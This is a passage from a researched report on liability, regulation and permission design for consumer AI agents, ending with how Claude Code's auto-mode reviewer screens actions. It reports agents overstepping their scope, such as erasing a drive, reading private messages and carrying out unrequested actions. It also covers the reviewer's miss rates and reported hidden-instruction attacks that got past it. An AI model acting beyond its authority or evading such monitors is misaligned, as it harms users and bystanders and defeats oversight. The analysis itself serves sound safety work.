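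Under that proviso, if Antigravity erased a drive like that of the Greek designer Tassos after the directive took effect, the owner could perhaps claim for family photos but not for client work. The owner would also have to show that the product was defective, although courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect. The directive exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which could exclude some agents.

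The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a traveller whose agent booked a flight for the wrong week. The airline has a booking in the traveller's name, paid for with the traveller's card, and no reason to suspect a mistake. Nearly every US state recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents", even if no person reviewed the terms. British shoppers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates. The traveller could return a suitcase that the agent bought by mistake, but probably couldn't get a refund for the ticket. If the traveller then made a claim against the agent's provider, the provider's terms would be an obstacle.

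Financial regulation could shift some of this responsibility. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has warned technology firms that they must assess whether their agents provide payment services or financial advice. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a firm from the rules.

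### What regulators expect of settings and defaults

In its statement, the CMA says suppliers must give people the information they need, at sign-up and during use, to understand what different levels of access and autonomy could lead to. Users must be able to exercise control easily and know what effect each choice will have. The CMA reasons that suppliers "will always have far more information" than customers about how an agent works and where it fails.

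On this reading, OpenClaw's warning that it is "inherently risky" would not be enough if a consumer business relied on it alone, because it doesn't explain what each setting permits. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" might not be enough either, since OpenAI gives no full list of what counts as low-risk. Both conclusions apply a general statement to specific products, though, and a court could disagree.

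The CMA doesn't tell companies which autonomy setting to preset. Instead, it and the ICO jointly advise consumers to check how much the agent can do without asking and to remember that they can start with the most limited mode. The research on defaults suggests that few people will follow this advice. A rule about the preset would also reach people who don't.

Data protection law has a rule about defaults, but it covers only personal data. The GDPR requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. A regulator could ask whether an agent needs to read every notification on a user's phone to remind them about dinner.

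The ICO has told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO's general position on agents, as its official Richard Nevinson put it, is that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026).

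According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business that uses an agent to deal with customers is responsible for what it does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. A hotel is therefore responsible if its agent misstates the refund policy, but the guidance doesn't establish who is responsible if the traveller's own agent misreads a correct policy.

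Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. IMDA asks organisations to limit what an agent can access from the start and to define when a person must approve its actions. It also expects users to take some responsibility once the organisation has told them what the agent can do.

The law is still unsettled. In April 2026 a forum of four UK regulators, including the CMA and the ICO, said that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Firms had asked the forum for rules tied to different levels of autonomy.

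### Does accepting the risk transfer it?

There is a reasonable case that the user does. The user chose the agent, decided what to connect, knows best which files matter and gets the benefit. If a provider had to pay for every mistake, it would probably remove the features most likely to cause one, and users willing to risk a wrong booking would lose an agent that can make bookings. People also knowingly accept risks when they hire a van or buy a chainsaw.

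Unlike a chainsaw's owner, an agent's user often doesn't know even roughly what the tool will do. How well a click shows that the user accepted a risk therefore depends on what was on the screen. Someone who approves "€180, Lisbon, 8 May" has accepted that purchase, but agreeing that an agent is powerful and risky is much vaguer, and it would be odd to treat it as agreement to each of the thousands of actions that follow.

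Defaults further weaken the case for holding users responsible. Claude Code switched some users to auto mode without their clicking anything. Anthropic also knows far more than users do about how often auto mode fails, and it hasn't published the share of all sessions that end in serious harm, which users would need to judge the risk.

Providers reply that users stay in charge. OpenAI promoted its agent with the phrase "you're always in control", and Meta told Axios that Muse's users can limit a permission to a single task or transaction. Users can also revoke access. Someone who ignores a clear and convenient control bears some of the blame, but these controls work only for future actions. Robb could have withdrawn his permission at any time, but he learned what it allowed only after the buyer had come and gone.

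Jenkins and colleagues say that to oversee an agent effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and fixing problems. Most consumer agents give users the authority and some of the power, but the information is often in logs that another company holds.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to agents, his rule divides responsibility case by case. Summer Yue could easily have connected her inbox with read-only access, but only OpenClaw's developers could have built a stop button that worked from her phone. It would have been far easier for Meta to ask separately about sharing an address than for Robb to guess that "Allow Always" included it.

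### People who never clicked anything

Calabresi's test covers only the user and the provider, but an agent that reads a mailbox also reads what other people wrote. Muse reminded the Meta employee about a Signal message from her sister, who had not agreed to anything, whatever the employee herself had accepted beforehand. The buyer who brought his family to Robb's building had not agreed to anything either.

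*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that Muse may also hold information about users' friends, relatives and contacts who don't use it and can't opt out. The providers' reply about choice and revocation doesn't apply to these people, because they never had a setting to change.

The GDPR exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal purposes, so the traveller doesn't need to ask friends before letting an agent sort their emails. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the agent, and the friends keep their rights against it, including the right to ask what data it holds about them. But they can't use those rights until they find out that the agent has read their messages.

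### Did Muse have permission to read a journalist's messages?

In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, denied it, saying that Muse could read the contents of Apple's Messages app only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that gives an app access to protected files, and Muse's own Messages connector.

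David Singleton, the Meta executive who later responded to Robb, described the steps in more detail, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026). He said the user must grant Full Disk Access and confirm this in the Mac's own settings, after which Muse restarts. The user can choose how much access Muse has to Messages only after these steps. Singleton said even a bug in Muse couldn't get round the Mac's protections. But Aten said Full Disk Access had been off when Muse read the messages.

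In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), an independent developer, describes testing Meta's claim. Reece first added code to another Mac app to try to open the Messages database, but macOS blocked the attempt. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling a second app that already had Full Disk Access, and macOS displayed a confirmation request, which Aten would presumably have noticed.

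These tests are good evidence that an app can't ordinarily read the database without permission, but they don't show how Aten's Mac was set up that day. Aten might have granted access earlier and forgotten, or Muse might have obtained the text by another route. Muse told Aten that it had read his notifications, an explanation that Reece considers a clear hallucination. Reports in November that Muse could read notifications on Android phones show that blocking an agent from a messaging app's files doesn't always keep the messages from it, but they don't prove Reece wrong, because a Mac works differently.

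Singleton's assurance about bugs holds only while Full Disk Access is off. Once a user grants that access, perhaps so that Muse can tidy some folders, macOS no longer protects the messages from Muse, and the remaining barrier is Meta's own connector setting.

A dated record of each permission change and a log of where Muse got the text could have settled the matter. Neither side published these, and Reece concludes that it is "really hard to go back in time" and work out what went wrong. More logging would help in the next dispute, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that a log detailed enough to prove what an agent read would be another record of private messages, including those of people who never agreed to any of it.

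## Can a better setup screen help users choose?

The CMA wants people to understand at sign-up what different levels of access and autonomy could lead to. Recent studies suggest that people already have fairly clear views about what an agent should do without asking, but are much worse at turning those views into settings that protect them.

### What people weigh

Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant a request if it was read-only. Most were also more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or if the access had clear bounds (81.3%). Most were less willing to let an agent delete files (69.2%) or do something that didn't fit the task (67.3%). Over half would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or give an agent full administrator rights (56.1%).

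The 18 interviews showed that people also care whether they can undo an action. One interviewee relied on backups and saved versions of the code to recover from mistakes, but still preferred to do any deleting personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone and how.

Whether an action suits the task is the hardest of these concerns to address on a setup screen. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which the permission allowed. Because users choose a setting before the task exists, it can limit where an agent acts but can't ensure that its actions suit the task.

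These answers are self-reports from volunteers who build software. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied people with less experience of agents. Their participants were 20 computer science students who had all used chatbots, but few had delegated much to an agent. The students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each task on five-point scales.

The students trusted OpenClaw least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. Their trust averaged 3.10 for that task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others, and their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes, but the students were as relaxed about it as about looking up a payment deadline. For the assignment, the agent only named the right file, and the student still had to submit it.

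Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people become wary when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone don't make them wary. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first, so the ratings are partly a reaction to that design.

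Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but they objected to the agent sending it unchecked, a reaction Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret". One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still expected a chance to review it first. Similarly, a user who types "reply to the hotel" may not feel that they have approved whatever the reply contains.

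*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 everyday tasks and said how much of each they would want an AI to do. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support.

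The enthusiasm for delegating communication can be consistent with the students' reaction to the email. The survey asked how much of the work an AI should do, and a person can want it to do nearly all of it and still want to check the result. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or control. Some people may take approval for granted, and others may not think about it until an email has been sent.

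People also disagreed with each other. For personal finance, 17.0% of answers gave the AI the entire task and 18.7% gave it none, so any single preset would be wrong for many users. One autonomy setting for the whole agent is also too coarse, because the same person may want different treatment for searching, sending and paying. Setup screens could instead let users set a rule for each kind of action.

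### When people set their own rules

Ting Yan tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated day in which an assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

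There were three groups:

- **Per-action approval** (34 people). Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people). A model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach.
- **Own rules** (35 people). Before the day began, participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. No option was preselected.

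All the groups saw the same plain-language description of each action.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who used their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the first difference was still statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

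Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants explicitly approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that the agent carried out.

Yan argues that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision, because people who choose it still have to decide case by case. Every action that used private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without getting in the way of any task. Even so, 23 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Those who chose "ask" couldn't have known in advance that every such action would be overreach, so keeping their options open was reasonable.

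This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. Someone who chooses "ask" for everything is in much the same position as someone in the per-action group. The difference arose at the prompts, where people who had set rules approved two-thirds of the overreach. Fewer prompts can't be the whole reason, because the automated-review group saw about as few and approved less than half of the overreach.

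Perhaps people who have set rules assume that any action they are asked about is within bounds, or feel that they have already been careful. This is a guess, since Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons. Some approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers about a few example actions, which they had all judged before the day began. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask" rule got a prompt for an overreach action after answering "never" to the matching example, and they approved 24 of these prompts. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have been approving prompts without much thought.

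Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and their ratings did not reliably differ between groups. A vendor that judges its setup screen by asking users whether they feel in control could therefore conclude that a weak design works well.

The automated-review result matters for products that send only suspicious actions to the user. The model referred every overreach action to users, who approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked every referred action instead of asking, no overreach action would have gone ahead, but users would also have lost three useful actions. However, the prompts described each action neutrally and gave no reason for concern.

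The experiment has several limits. Participants weren't risking their own money or messages. Overreach isn't always harmful, either. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the per-action group allowed and many people would welcome. The three designs differed in several ways, so it's unclear which feature made the rules perform badly. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original randomised sample, the gap between rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample had set rules.

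### Could different wording or narrower rules help?

Yan's rule screen used active choice, which is in theory the better design when people procrastinate and their needs differ. No version of the screen had a preset, so the experiment can't show whether active choice beats a default for agents. The pension form made employees say yes or no to joining the plan, but Yan's participants could complete the screen by choosing to decide later. A screen that offers "ask" alongside "allow" and "never" may therefore produce very few decisions, even if everyone answers it.

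The rules also named plain consequences, such as "delete something", instead of technical tools. All of Yan's participants saw plain descriptions, so the experiment didn't measure how much the wording helped. The evidence that concrete wording works comes from browser warnings. A post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, by a researcher who studied malware warnings with David Modic, reports that people ignored a general warning that a page "might harm your computer" but paid attention when the warning said the page would try to steal their bank details.

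Plain wording creates a technical problem because the software has to identify each tool's consequences. Yan built a classifier that assigns each tool to a category based on its name and description. With simulated "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have, so a setup screen could not have guaranteed a rule such as "never delete anything." The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so ordinary performance may be better.

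Example actions might show users what a rule covers. Yan's participants saw two examples for each category before they set their rules, but the study had no comparison group without examples. In 66 of the 140 cases, a participant gave different answers to the two examples in a category, which suggests that the categories may have been too broad. In 53 of those 66 cases, the participant then chose "ask" as the rule, perhaps because no firm rule fitted both answers.

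Yan proposes showing users which actions would trigger prompts under an "ask" rule, and about how often. Yan also proposes suggesting narrower rules based on users' later decisions. The experiment did not test any of these ideas.

Some evidence from agents supports narrower rules. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that replaces "Always Allow" with several limited options. If an agent is about to email a brochure to a customer, for example, the user can choose which files it may attach and who may receive them. Ordinary code then compares each later request with those limits. Another brochure for the same customer goes through, while a file from a different folder triggers a new prompt.

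In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary interface, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. In recordings of 50 real agent sessions, the system detected 278 of the 291 times an agent went outside its limits. Li and colleagues tested their own system on a very small group, and people's willingness to save a limited rule doesn't show that they chose the right limits. The options also appeared in prompts during the work, when users had a real file and a real recipient to consider, and a setup screen would have to supply those details some other way.

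### Forcing attention to the key line

A well-worded option doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialogs that made people look at the most important line before they could choose the risky option. In one version people had to retype the line, and in another they had to swipe the mouse across it. In a third, a yellow highlight moved towards the line while the risky option's button stayed disabled for a few seconds. People could always cancel immediately.

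Participants thought they were reviewing online games. In the first experiment, one game's website prompted them to install software from either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". In the second, the game requested permission to either store a website cookie or access every file on the computer. The table shows the share of people who went ahead with each design.

| Design | Fake publisher | Real publisher | Access to all files | Website cookie |
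|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Retype the key line | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake software almost as often as the real software. Forcing them to look at the publisher's name roughly halved installations of the fake software and barely affected installations of the real software.

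The permission experiment, which more closely resembles an agent's setup, was less encouraging. The new designs greatly reduced harmful grants, but they also made people less willing to allow a harmless cookie. The groups that saw them had only about 30 to 40 people each, and most of the improvements over the ordinary dialog weren't statistically significant. Judging a permission takes more thought than spotting a misspelt company name, which is obvious once someone looks at it, and some people may have given up.

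In a third experiment, participants repeatedly dismissed the same dialog before its key line changed to an instruction to press "No". Between 44% and 74% of participants shown attention-forcing designs obeyed it the first time, compared with at most 20% of the others. The typical first swipe took 37 seconds because people had to learn what to do, but later swipes took under five seconds.

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated and extended the habituation experiment, with 1,236 participants in all. They confirmed that the swipe design affected how often people followed the instruction. People also followed it more often when a wrong answer cost them money they had earned, which suggests that such designs may work somewhat better when users have something to lose.

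Neither team tested an AI agent. Their designs delay the user, which would be maddening at every prompt but should be tolerable once, on a setup screen. However, the designs work by directing people to a single line, so requiring a swipe for each of ten permissions would probably lose the benefit. They also can't supply missing knowledge. Retyping "delete email permanently" makes people read the words, but it doesn't tell them how often the agent deletes the wrong message.

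### A setup screen for the inbox and the trip

The table shows how this evidence applies to the traveller who types "Clear my inbox and book the trip to Lisbon in May," though nobody has tested the whole screen.

| What the traveller sees | Evidence or guess behind it |
|---|---|
| The permission questions come after the first request and refer to it. | A guess, based on Salerno and colleagues' finding that people judge a permission by its fit with the task. |
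| "The agent can read, archive and send email. It can't delete email permanently, and it has no access to your bank account or private messages." These limits are preset. | The mail provider rejects actions outside the granted scope. Many of Salerno and colleagues' respondents ruled out access to sensitive data altogether. |
| "Replies to the hotel and the dentist: send them, or show me each one first?" Neither option is preselected, and the agent shows every message to anyone else before sending it. | The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to see an email before it went out. Li and colleagues' participants used permissions limited to particular recipients. Asking at setup is a guess. |
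| "Buy one return flight, costing up to €___, with no extras." The agent shows an itemised total before it pays. | Wheeler and colleagues found that people were keen to delegate travel but often wanted the final say. The spending limit is a guess. |
| Next to "show me first": "Expect about four messages a day." | Yan's proposal, untested. The vendor would need usage data to make the estimate honest. |
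| To turn on permanent deletion or remove the spending limit, the traveller must swipe across a line describing the consequence. | Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this on software installation and permission dialogs, not on agents. |
| Before finishing, three examples: an email the agent will archive without asking, a reply it will show first and a purchase it can't make. | A guess, close to Yan's proposal for previews. |

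The screen lets the traveller choose to be asked first about particular kinds of message, but it has no general "ask me first" option. It also doesn't rely on a prominent "safe" button like the one in Chrome's redesigned warning, because the vendor can't know whether this traveller should let the agent answer the hotel.

The preset limits on access probably matter most, and Yan's counts give a rough estimate of their effect. Three of the seven overreach actions were reading bank transactions, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. If the agent had been unable to do any of these and people had answered every other prompt as they did, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 63% for people with their own rules, from 54% to 71% with automated review, and from 60% to 75% with per-action approval. With the limits, people with their own rules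 would have blocked slightly more overreach than the per-action group did without them.

Access limits can't do the same for spending, because an agent that books a flight has to be able to pay. If the fare is €40 under the traveller's limit, the agent can still add a €12 insurance policy. The payment software could refuse a second purchase, but many airlines sell insurance in the same transaction as the ticket. The itemised total would then be the last check, and 19 of the 31 people in Yan's rules group who were asked about insurance approved it. Some travellers would probably still end up with a policy they never requested, but that is less serious than losing their email, which the mail provider would prevent even if they had read nothing on the screen.

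## Can autonomy be granted gradually instead of at setup?

The traveller has to make decisions about emails and purchases on the setup screen, before the agent has written or bought anything. Alternatively, an agent could start with little freedom and gain more as it works. On phones and browsers, users already make some decisions at the moment of use instead of at installation, and agent developers are trying several versions of the same idea.

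### What phones and browsers changed

The Android page that Felt and colleagues studied in 2012 listed every permission before the user installed the app. In 2015, Android moved these requests to run time, when an app first needed something like the camera. A request that appears just after the user taps a camera button is easier to understand, and a user who refuses it loses one feature instead of the whole app. But the answer still applied if the app later needed the same access for another reason. In 2020, Android 11 added one-time grants for the camera, microphone and location. It also began removing permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for several months.

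*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera et al., 2017) discusses a further step in which the phone would grant requests that are clearly appropriate in context, refuse clearly inappropriate ones and ask only when it can't tell. People disagree about which uses of their data are acceptable, so the software would have to predict each user's answer.

Google's Chrome browser has used prediction to handle websites' requests to send notifications. In March 2020, these requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts, and people granted 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, in *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, tested a quieter request that showed a small crossed-out bell instead of a box. Chrome showed it to people who had refused several requests in a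 row, and on websites whose requests almost everyone refused. In a test with more than 40 million users, people had to deny or dismiss requests up to 30% less often, and the share of requests they granted fell by less than 5%.

Those two rules covered few requests, so Google replaced the first with a model that runs on the user's device. It predicts the answer from the person's recent decisions and from details such as whether they have just clicked on the page. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model on more than 20 million requests. Chrome used it for 43% of notification requests and quietened 96% of those. When the model predicted that a user wouldn't grant a request, it was right over 99% of the time. In a survey of 13,100 users, 84% called the quieter requests at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about them.

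However, 51% of respondents hadn't noticed the quiet request. People can't grant a request they don't notice, so if Google counted those cases as correct predictions, the 99% is partly a result of the quiet design. A wrong prediction also does little harm here, because the person misses some notifications and can still turn them on. But an agent that wrongly predicts "yes" may send an email the person would not have approved.

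Google also identified the 30 most disruptive websites on desktop and the 30 most disruptive on mobile, and revoked Chrome notification permissions that users had granted them without adequate warning. By contrast, most of an agent's allow rules and account connections last until the user removes them.

Agents can't simply copy the run-time permission requests that phones use. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a phone app needs only a few resources, while an agent may need many pieces of data for a single task. If the agent asked about each one, the user would be back to approving everything.

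### Automating what the user always approves

Microsoft recommends gradual autonomy for its Azure SRE Agent, which keeps cloud services running. In Review mode, the agent investigates a problem and proposes a fix, such as restarting an app, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the fix and reports what it did. Microsoft's *Run Modes* advises teams to start with Review and observe the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then automate the kinds of fix they always approve. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on live systems and for security alerts.

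Granting autonomy gradually lets a team judge the agent by its performance on the team's own systems, and loosen one kind of task without loosening the rest. But "always approved" is a poor test of whether to automate an action. If someone approves everything without reading it, the actions nobody checked would qualify for automation first. Salerno and colleagues' warning that repeated approval may reflect only fatigue applies here.

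Even careful approval gives little evidence about rare dangers. If a team carefully checks 100 actions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be about 3%, because at that rate a run of 100 safe actions would happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that no more than one action in 2,000 is dangerous, the team would need about 6,000 safe actions in a row, which few teams will see in a month. Staged autonomy is therefore better at revealing common mistakes than rare disasters. A team could reasonably automate restarts of a test server after a good month, since a bad restart is easy to repair, but a month of good database deletions would be weak grounds for automating the next one.

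Microsoft gives no figures on how teams that follow its advice fare. Its documentation is also inconsistent about which mode they start in. *Run Modes* lists Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan, while another page lists Review. That page also describes an agent-wide setting, Review by default, that limits what any plan may do. A team that relied on the wrong page could skip the observation period without knowing it. According to *Run Modes*, Review covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails and post to Microsoft Teams without approval unless the team adds separate rules.

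### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also learn from a user's answers and apply them to new cases. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might share with a tool, participants could choose "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never".

The prediction system combines a language model that reads the person's earlier answers with a second model that finds people who answered similarly, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. The system predicted the person's answer correctly 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the roughly one-quarter of requests where it was most confident.

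The system's 85.1% accuracy is only about 16 points higher than a program that always said yes would have scored, because people allowed 69% of the requests in the test data. With no previous answers from a person, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always saying yes. Answers from one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even with a full history, it would have granted about 15% of the requests that people had refused. The test also left out every "ask next time" answer, so it covered only cases where people had firm preferences.

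Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of participants and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. One participant shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but mostly refused for finance, shopping and social ones. The system was right about this person only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied what it had learned in one area to the others.

A system that perfectly predicts a user's choices would also reproduce their mistakes. Some requests in the study included data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly thought such data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary, so an accurate assistant would overshare for almost everyone.

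*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to check in with the developer. For each proposed change, the agent computes a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its sensitivity for security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. Depending on the score, it proceeds silently, proceeds and mentions the change in a summary, or stops to ask. It asks less about a minor file after five approvals of changes to it, and more about an important file after three refusals. It also considers how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help it distinguish deliberate approvals from reflexive ones. Firm rules, such as never editing a certain folder, are separate from the learning system, so approvals can't weaken them.

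Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using invented decisions for a cautious and a permissive developer. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and caught all four changes that a separate model judged to need review. Claude Code, with the same preferences written out as rules, asked twice and caught two. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when no check was needed, and Claude Code never asked. The test shows that Hedwig's learning works roughly as intended, but a real developer who gets tired could train it to stop asking about changes that need review.

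### Fewer checks, at better moments

Users reject plans far more often than individual requests, so approving a plan may be a better use of their attention. But a plan can't cover everything that happens during the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out when an agent should pause for another check.

They assume that mistakes carry forward. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Frequent checks waste the user's time, but late ones mean more steps to search and repeat. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish is

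*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *R*(*j*) + Σ *Pₘ* × [*Dₘ* + *F* + *Aₘ* + *R*(*m* − 1)].

*C* is the time the check takes, and *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is right. *R*(*k*) is the shortest expected time from step *k* to the end. The sum covers each step *m* where the first mistake could have happened, and *Pₘ* is the probability that it happened there. If it did, the user spends *Dₘ* finding it and *F* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *Aₘ* repeating the work. The software works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that minimize the total. In one five-step example, the agent is right 70% of the time on each of the first two steps and 85% to 90% on the others. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best schedule is to check after the second and third steps, and then not again until the end.

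Zhou and colleagues tried such schedules with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

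The time comparison covered only runs in which the agent made a mistake. In other runs, the extra checks would only add time, so a more reliable agent would justify fewer of them. More importantly, the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. An email to the wrong person would count as a short delay. Zhou and colleagues suggest including other losses in the model and requiring checks before high-stakes actions.

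An agent could also ask for approval only when an action seems risky. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), 450 people gave an agent real personal information, including things they didn't want others in the conversation to know. The agent then spoke for them in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. One group had to approve every message, while another let the agent send messages without approval. In the third group, a separate model checked for sensitive information, and the agent asked for approval only when the model found some.

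People in the third group felt more in control than those who approved every message. They were also better at identifying private information in the agent's messages, although every group saw the same reminder about sensitive information. This fits the evidence on habituation, since people notice rare interruptions more easily than frequent ones.

Yan's results were less encouraging, because people with automated review still approved 46% of the overreach it referred to them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants were protecting their own secrets and a reminder pointed to the problem, while Yan's prompts didn't explain why there might be cause for concern. Risk-based approval may therefore work best when the prompt explains the risk and the user knows something that the software doesn't. It still depends on the detector, because if the detector misses something, the agent sends it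 without asking.

### How Claude Code's reviewer works

Auto mode in Claude Code goes further and lets a model make most of the decisions. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an action goes through up to three steps:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do those covered by the user's narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, on the assumption that the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
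3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the automated reviewer.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it directly. A separate check scans the files and pages for such instructions and warns the agent. But the reviewer also misses useful information this way. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, nothing the reviewer receives shows whether the number came from a search or a guess.

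The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 6.6% of a small set of real overreach by agents and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it. Adding this stage cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite its history.

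Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some requests, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After other blocks, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface for asking the user, it stops.

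Anthropic has improved the reviewer since March, cutting its miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. The new version also did better on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, though it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Outsiders can't fully examine the reviewer. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, had to test it from inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released the source code. In a commissioned test, no hidden-instruction attack succeeded in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. That caution seems justified, because *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes a researcher's August report of successful attacks in a small number of trials.

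### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

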